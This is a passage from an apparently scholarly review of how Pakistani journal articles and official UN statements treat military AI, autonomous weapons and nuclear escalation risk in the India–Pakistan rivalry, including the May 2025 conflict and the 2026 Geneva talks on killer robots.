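A regional code of conduct for strategic non-nuclear weapons would need that agreement, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that India does not want to talk. They do not specify the code's terms, and because the category runs from ransomware to missile defence, it is hard to see what the two governments would be promising. They also suggest that Pakistan invest in hypersonic or manoeuvring missiles of its own, which India would presumably view much as Khan and colleagues view India's missiles.

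### "Techno-deterrence" and the space for limited war

Waseem and colleagues also start from the idea that nuclear weapons now work alongside many other tools. They use "techno-deterrence" for the role of surveillance, drones, cyber operations and satellites, though they never define the term. In their account, these technologies mainly give leaders less time to decide, because sensors are better and weapons have longer range, and make the signals they receive more ambiguous. A drone that crosses the border might be taking pictures, preparing to kill someone or scouting for a larger attack. A cyberattack on an early-warning system could make it report a missile launch that never happened.

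Better surveillance also makes it harder to hide missiles and submarines. Waseem and colleagues briefly mention this as a loss of surprise, but it is more serious than that for Pakistan, whose arsenal depends on concealment.

Their best example of a false signal involves no advanced technology. Indian media wrongly reported an imminent attack on Karachi, and Pakistan raised its alert level in response. They also write that the two militaries had no official communication until the United States intervened. The false report and the lack of communication caused the kind of confusion that they expect from drones and hacked sensors, so the better communication they recommend would be useful whatever happens with AI.

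The article's first keyword is "AI algorithms", but only three sentences in the text mention AI. According to the first, AI algorithms and hypersonic missiles both shorten the time for decisions. According to the second, people in both countries now discuss deterrence in an age of AI. The third reports a warning that a battle might begin with AI or code. Waseem and colleagues cite Topychkanov's volume once, to support a point about cognitive bias.

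Waseem and colleagues describe similar drones very differently depending on who flies them. They say India's armed drones offer "deniable options of coercion" and make it politically easier to use force across the border. They present Pakistan's as a necessary counter that strengthens surveillance and denies India easy strikes. Pakistan may well have bought its drones in response to India's, but an Indian officer watching one cross the border could not tell that it was defensive. The article makes this point about ambiguity a few lines later but doesn't apply it to Pakistan.

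The article concludes that the space for limited conventional war under the nuclear shadow is "non-existent", but its own case study shows two nuclear powers fighting such a war for four days. Earlier, Waseem and colleagues write that nuclear deterrence seems to have prevented total war but did not stop either country from attacking the other, and they expect repeated crises. They also cite the stability–instability paradox, the theory that confidence in nuclear deterrence makes smaller conflicts more likely, which would predict this kind of fighting.

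The claim could mean that India can no longer expect to fight a limited war with few losses. The loss of aircraft gives that reading some support. But the wording is close to a statement they quote from Lieutenant General Nauman Zakria, who said in May 2026 that Pakistan's response had "debunked the notion of space for war in South Asia". A general has good reason to say this to India whether or not it is true. An academic finding needs evidence, and the evidence they present suggests the opposite.

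### Other articles on AI in the journal

*Margalla Papers* has published at least three other articles since 2025 whose main subject is AI. Ullah and Kakar (2025), in *Robotic Replication of Living Things and Implications for Warfare*, study military robots that copy animals, including how they swarm and cooperate. They expect such machines to adapt better to surprises on the battlefield, but see serious ethical and legal problems and call for international agreement on binding rules. Bashir and Zahid (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as New Capital*, examine US–China competition, in which American controls on chip exports push China to develop its own technology. *Algorithmic Hybrid Warfare* (2026) is about disinformation in the Russia–Ukraine war and finds that Russia's operations had the wider international reach.

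None of the three has the India–Pakistan rivalry as its main case. The study of disinformation appeared in the same issue as Waseem and colleagues' article, which describes false reports spreading during the May 2025 conflict but does not discuss whether AI helped produce them.

### What outside authors report about AI in the conflict

India says it used AI in May 2025. Sareen (2025), in *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia*, describes two Indian air-defence systems. The air force's Integrated Air Command and Control System combines data from radars, aircraft and satellites, filters out noise and predicts where a threat is heading. The army's Akashteer classifies threats, ranks them and recommends a response. Sareen writes that this cut reaction times from minutes to seconds and moved operators from controlling each engagement to supervising the system. This is much closer to the war at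 machine speed that Masood and Baig feared than anything in the two later articles. Sareen, however, credits AI with reducing false alarms and so helping to prevent escalation. Both effects are possible, because software can make fewer mistakes than people but leave less time to catch the ones it makes.

Sareen's figures deserve little confidence. Sareen reports that India intercepted 100% of incoming threats, but an Indian military spokesperson acknowledged on 10 May that Pakistan had caused limited damage at four air force stations. Sareen also lists eight Pakistani airbases as damaged, but the list names only six different bases, because Nur Khan is the base at Chaklala and Shahbaz is the base at Jacobabad. Sareen interviewed six people, two of whom worked with start-ups that supply India's defence programmes, and concedes that evidence linking AI to decisive outcomes "remains scant".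 Sareen finds no conclusive evidence that Pakistan used AI widely in combat, but admits to having few open sources. A year later, a commentary in The Jerusalem Post called the conflict a watershed for military AI between nuclear powers, a claim that goes well beyond Sareen's evidence.

According to an April 2026 analysis in South Asian Voices, a Stimson Center publication, an Indian officer said that India had used an AI system with 94% accuracy to help choose targets. The system compared live data from drones, radars and satellites with 26 years of records on Pakistani units, including their radio emissions, equipment and movements. The accuracy figure means little unless we know what the officer was measuring. If it was the share of targets that the system identified correctly, a list of 200 would contain about 12 mistakes.

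Some of those mistakes could be very dangerous. *South Asian Voices* points out that rocket, artillery and missile units can look alike to sensors, and Pakistan carries both the conventional Fateh-1 and the nuclear-capable Nasr in truck-mounted launch tubes. An Indian strike meant for the Fateh-1 might hit the Nasr, and Pakistan might conclude that India had begun to destroy its nuclear forces. Khan and colleagues covered most of the elements of this argument, including the mixing of conventional and nuclear systems and the use of AI in targeting, but did not connect them.

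In *AI Is Quietly Reshaping Nuclear Risk in South Asia*, the analyst Sahar Khan (2026) stresses, as Sial did in 2020, the importance of what a state believes about its rival's AI. Pakistan may feel pressure to act early in a crisis if it thinks AI helps India track Pakistani mobile launchers. Sahar Khan's proposals are narrower and more concrete than a code of conduct: a hotline between the two countries for drone incidents, a second confirmation before automated air defences widen their targets in an unclear situation, and a commitment by both sides not to mount cyberattacks near each other's nuclear command systems.

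Indian analysts have similar worries. *Emerging Threat Vectors*, an article from a defence institute in New Delhi, warns that autonomy leaves less time for decisions, makes attacks harder to attribute and changes how states control escalation. It names China and Pakistan as the source of the danger.

The Belfer Center's *Strategic Assurance Dilemma*, a paper presented at Harvard, examines how a state convinces its opponent that it does not intend to escalate, a problem that both *Margalla Papers* articles largely pass over. It argues that AI shows each side more of the other's capabilities but not its intentions, so even restraint can look like preparation. But reassurance can also fail for reasons unrelated to AI. On 7 May 2025, India described its first strikes as "non-escalatory", and Pakistan retaliated anyway. Better surveillance might make such a promise easier to believe if it showed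 Pakistan that India's missile units had stayed in their barracks.

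## Pakistan's official position and its armed forces' AI programmes, 2013–2026

Pakistan's diplomats began warning about autonomous weapons ten years before Masood and Baig did. On 30 May 2013, in a UN Human Rights Council debate, Pakistan called for a ban on such weapons before any country had fielded them. It was the first country to do so, by almost a year, according to a list kept by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations.

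### From a ban to a protocol

In autumn 2016, Pakistan told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that autonomous weapons would be illegal, unethical and destabilising. It wanted countries developing them to stop production immediately.

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members have discussed the subject since 2014. In December 2016, a conference of its members, chaired by the Pakistani diplomat Tehmina Janjua, set up a formal group of government experts on these weapons. A 2017 United Nations record names Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian ambassador, as the group's chair.

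Pakistan's demand has since narrowed. By autumn 2023, Pakistan was asking for a new CCW protocol containing both prohibitions and regulations, and it had submitted its own proposal for a legal instrument. In 2025 it said the protocol should prohibit autonomous weapons that operate without human control or cannot comply with the law of armed conflict, a smaller class of weapons than it had first wanted to ban. A drone that picks its own targets while an officer supervises might be legal, depending on what counts as human control, which Pakistan did not define.

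### The 2025 submission on military AI

Pakistan set out this position in a submission to the UN, which had asked governments for their views on military AI. Pakistan argued that deterrence relies on human rationality, perception and political judgement, so giving AI part of the decision makes accidental escalation more likely. It supported the principle of human control over the use of nuclear weapons and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. The United States, Britain and France had gone further in 2022 by declaring that they would keep human control over their own nuclear weapons. Pakistan did not describe how its own command system would apply the principle.

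Much of the submission is about conventional forces. It warned that software that speeds up a battle would leave leaders less time for diplomacy, and that commanders may trust a flawed recommendation because a machine produced it. Pakistan also warned that AI-aided surveillance could give a government false confidence that it can find and destroy its opponent's nuclear weapons. The submission never mentions India, but Pakistani analysts have the same fear about Indian counterforce. Pakistan added that AI could lower "the threshold for armed conflict", whereas Masood and Baig's claim is about the nuclear threshold.

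Pakistan wrote surprisingly little about arms races in its submission. In one paragraph, it warns that the spread of military AI could start new ones and that armed groups might acquire the technology. It does not discuss a race between a richer and a poorer state, although that is Pakistan's own situation. It raises inequality mainly when demanding that developing countries have a say in the rules and fair access to civilian AI.

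Pakistan wanted several UN bodies to share the work. The CCW would handle humanitarian and legal questions, and the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva would handle nuclear ones. States would use the Conference to negotiate a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions and a ban on using AI to target nuclear command systems or manipulate data. They would also limit AI capabilities that could trigger pre-emptive strikes.

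These are sensible proposals, but the Conference on Disarmament is a poor place to pursue them. It decides by consensus and has not negotiated a treaty since 1996. Since 2009, Pakistan has blocked talks there on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons. In its submission, Pakistan praises the consensus rule for protecting every state's vital security interests, but it would also let India prevent any negotiation on military AI.

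### The Geneva agreement and India's objections

The CCW's expert group finished its work in September 2026. Its chair told a UN meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus (United Nations, 2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says the report was significantly watered down, but that a record number of states now support negotiating binding rules.

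The CCW's members met in Geneva that November and agreed on the 21st to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Pakistan had wanted a binding protocol for years but was not one of the seven countries that had proposed, before the meeting, to start negotiations. The outcome also fell short of hopes in Islamabad, where CISS's *Will states be able to regulate autonomous weapons* (2026) had treated 2026 as the final date for concluding a framework.

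A few days later, Pakistan raised the nuclear part of its case at the UN Security Council. Geo News' *At UNSC, Pakistan seeks AI guardrails to curb arms race* (2026) reports that Ambassador Syed Haider Shah called for human control over nuclear decisions and an absolute ban on using AI to target nuclear command systems. Pakistan had made both demands in its 2025 submission.

India has opposed a ban throughout. Mirza and Mujahid (2025) point out in *AI Arms Race And Strategic Stability Between India And Pakistan* that in 2023 India was one of only four countries to vote against a General Assembly resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons. The others were Belarus, Mali and Russia. Pakistan voted in favour.

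India explained its approach at a preparatory meeting in September 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* (2026). Its ambassador called the CCW the appropriate forum and praised the "fine balance" it strikes between military necessity and humanitarian imperatives. The ambassador said that because countries face "differing security realities", any instrument should be based on common ground and avoid fragmenting the rules. India presumably fears a separate treaty that many states would join but the main military powers would not.

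India takes a similar view of landmines. It supports the CCW protocol that regulates them, citing the defence needs of countries with long borders. Like India, Pakistan has not joined the treaty that bans anti-personnel mines.

The two countries are closer on autonomous weapons than their votes suggest. India welcomed the expert group's "two-tier approach", which generally means prohibiting weapons that cannot comply with the law and regulating the rest. Pakistan has wanted something similar since 2023, but it wants a binding protocol, and India did not commit to one.

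### What Pakistan's forces are building

According to Mirza and Mujahid, the Air Force set up its Centre for Artificial Intelligence and Computing in 2020, and the Army set up a centre for emerging technologies within its Cyber Command in 2022. Both services were therefore taking AI seriously before *Margalla Papers* published its first article on autonomous weapons, but the dates don't show what either centre has put into service.

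Pakistan's spending on military AI is also hard to compare with India's. Mirza and Mujahid put the cost of Pakistan's National Centre of Robotics and Automation, announced in 2018, at $1.67 million, and contrast it with the $1.25 billion India announced for AI in 2024, about 750 times as much. But the Indian programme is mainly civilian, and the Pakistani centre is a network of university laboratories, so neither figure measures military spending.

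Pakistan's armed drones are better documented. In September 2015 its Burraq drone killed militants near the Afghan border, which made Pakistan one of the first countries to use an armed drone in combat. Pakistan has since developed the Shahpar series and bought larger drones from China and Turkey. India said that Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places on the night of 8–9 May 2025, and that early examination of the wreckage suggested they were Songars, a Turkish model.

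An armed drone with a remote operator is not an autonomous weapon as Masood and Baig use the term. A loitering drone like the Harop is closer to one, and Pakistani companies now market loitering drones. The maker's programming may determine whether a person or software picks the target.

### The claim of deliberate restraint

Ahmed, Yaakub and Javed (2026), in *Escalation by Algorithm, Restraint by Architecture*, argue that Pakistan is deliberately holding back on military AI. They accept that it has published no doctrine on the subject, but say its engineers build caution into the systems. By their account, the software pauses for checks, a person has to authorise lethal force, and developers train models on local data so that the models do not misclassify local customs as threats. They call the delay "latency as doctrine".

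If they are right, Pakistan has an answer to one of Masood and Baig's worries, because its weapons could not escalate a crisis before anyone had time to intervene. But Masood and Baig also feared that a slower army would lose at machine speed and then turn to its nuclear weapons, and delay makes that problem worse.

The main evidence is 15 anonymous interviews with officers, engineers, academics and advisers, held between November 2023 and February 2024 and again in May 2025. Such access is unusual. One respondent from a state AI centre said, "Our doctrine lives in the fail-safes, not on paper." A former brigadier offered a believable motive: Pakistan learned from the sanctions after its nuclear tests to expect punishment for mistakes that the world forgives when the United States makes them.

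Still, many of the interviewees were describing their own institutions' work, and the researchers do not report inspecting any system. Several interviews took place on 10 and 11 May 2025, the day of the ceasefire and the day after, when a Pakistani officer had strong reason to present Pakistan as careful and India as reckless.

The documents are weaker support than the interviews. Ahmed and colleagues cite only a procurement manual from India's defence research organisation for the statement that Pakistan has made delay a principle of its doctrine. They also cite a yearbook from Pakistan's Ministry of Defence Production, which they describe as favouring gradual adoption and avoiding quickly handing strikes over to machines. The yearbook is more relevant, but a country short of money and engineers would also adopt AI gradually.

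Their one example from combat has similar problems. They report that Pakistan's systems held back when Indian drones attacked in 2025, engaged once the drones crossed set thresholds, and brought down more than 70. They attribute this account to several interviewees, but the footnote lists only published articles. They date an adviser's remark about "buying time" against Pakistan's own machines to May 2025, but it is almost identical to one they date to December 2023. Air-defence crews also normally try to identify a target before firing, with or without AI.

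They also wrongly claim that autonomous systems misidentified the Pakistani soldiers killed at the Salala border post in 2011. Crewed American aircraft carried out that attack.

Ahmed and colleagues don't give a case in which Pakistan could have automated a decision and chose not to, so they can't show whether it is holding back or lacks the capability. Mirza and Mujahid, writing in the journal of another Islamabad think tank, describe nearly the opposite policy. They say India leads the race in military AI and forces Pakistan "to follow suit".

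Limits built into software also do little to reassure an opponent who cannot see them. Ahmed and colleagues therefore propose that India and Pakistan share information about their testing and built-in delays. This might calm Indian fears, but Indian planners would also learn how long a Pakistani system takes to respond.

### The four articles and the official line

The table compares Pakistan's 2025 submission with the four *Margalla Papers* articles.

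| Issue | Pakistan's submission | The articles |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | AI leaves less time for judgement and diplomacy | Masood and Baig agree, as do Waseem and colleagues |
| Nuclear command systems | States should not use AI to target them | Masood and Baig want a norm against attacking them at all; Khan and colleagues want Pakistan to harden its own |
| Counterforce | AI surveillance may create false confidence in a disarming strike | Khan and colleagues fear that missile defence will have this effect on India |
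| Human control | People should control nuclear use and lethal force | Shahid and Jamil recommend it for life-and-death decisions |
| Rules for autonomous weapons | A binding protocol should prohibit those without human control or unable to comply with the law | Masood and Baig call a ban impractical but want a treaty; Shahid and Jamil want a legal framework |
| Pakistan's own military AI | No discussion | No sustained discussion |

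The journal's articles match the government's position on speed and nuclear command systems, but this is weak evidence that the journal follows the government. Researchers in many countries make the same arguments, and Masood and Baig published theirs more than a year before Pakistan's submission.

Masood and Baig's doubt about a ban also departs from official policy less than it first appears to, because Pakistan had already moved from supporting a general ban to supporting a protocol of prohibitions and regulations by autumn 2023, shortly before their article came out. Their proposed non-proliferation regime fits less well with official policy, since Pakistan wants rules that all states negotiate on equal terms.

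Of the articles in the university's journal, Shahid and Jamil's departs furthest from the official line. Pakistan lists military necessity among the legal principles that a state risks violating if it lets machines select and attack targets, whereas Shahid and Jamil treat it as a reason to have autonomous weapons. Their emphasis is closer to India's statements in Geneva than to Pakistan's.

Khan and colleagues' proposed regional code of conduct fits Pakistan's request for UN guidelines on regional and global confidence-building measures. But the submission contains nothing like their proposal that Pakistan declare deep drone strikes to be acts of war. Such a declaration would be a deterrent threat, which is unlikely to appear in a document that calls for restraint from other countries.

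Pakistan's diplomats give more attention than the articles do to how AI itself can fail. They warn about attackers who corrupt training data and models that work in tests but fail in unfamiliar conditions. These dangers apply to any army that adopts AI, including Pakistan's.

Pakistani diplomats have an obvious reason not to discuss their country's own programmes at the UN. The journal's contributors have less excuse, since the Pakistani press had reported the opening of the Air Force's centre in 2020. The two later articles mention Pakistani drones, but mostly as achievements or as responses to Indian drones. None of the four articles examines how Indian planners might react to Pakistan's military AI, although that reaction is half of the security dilemma that Masood and Baig invoke.
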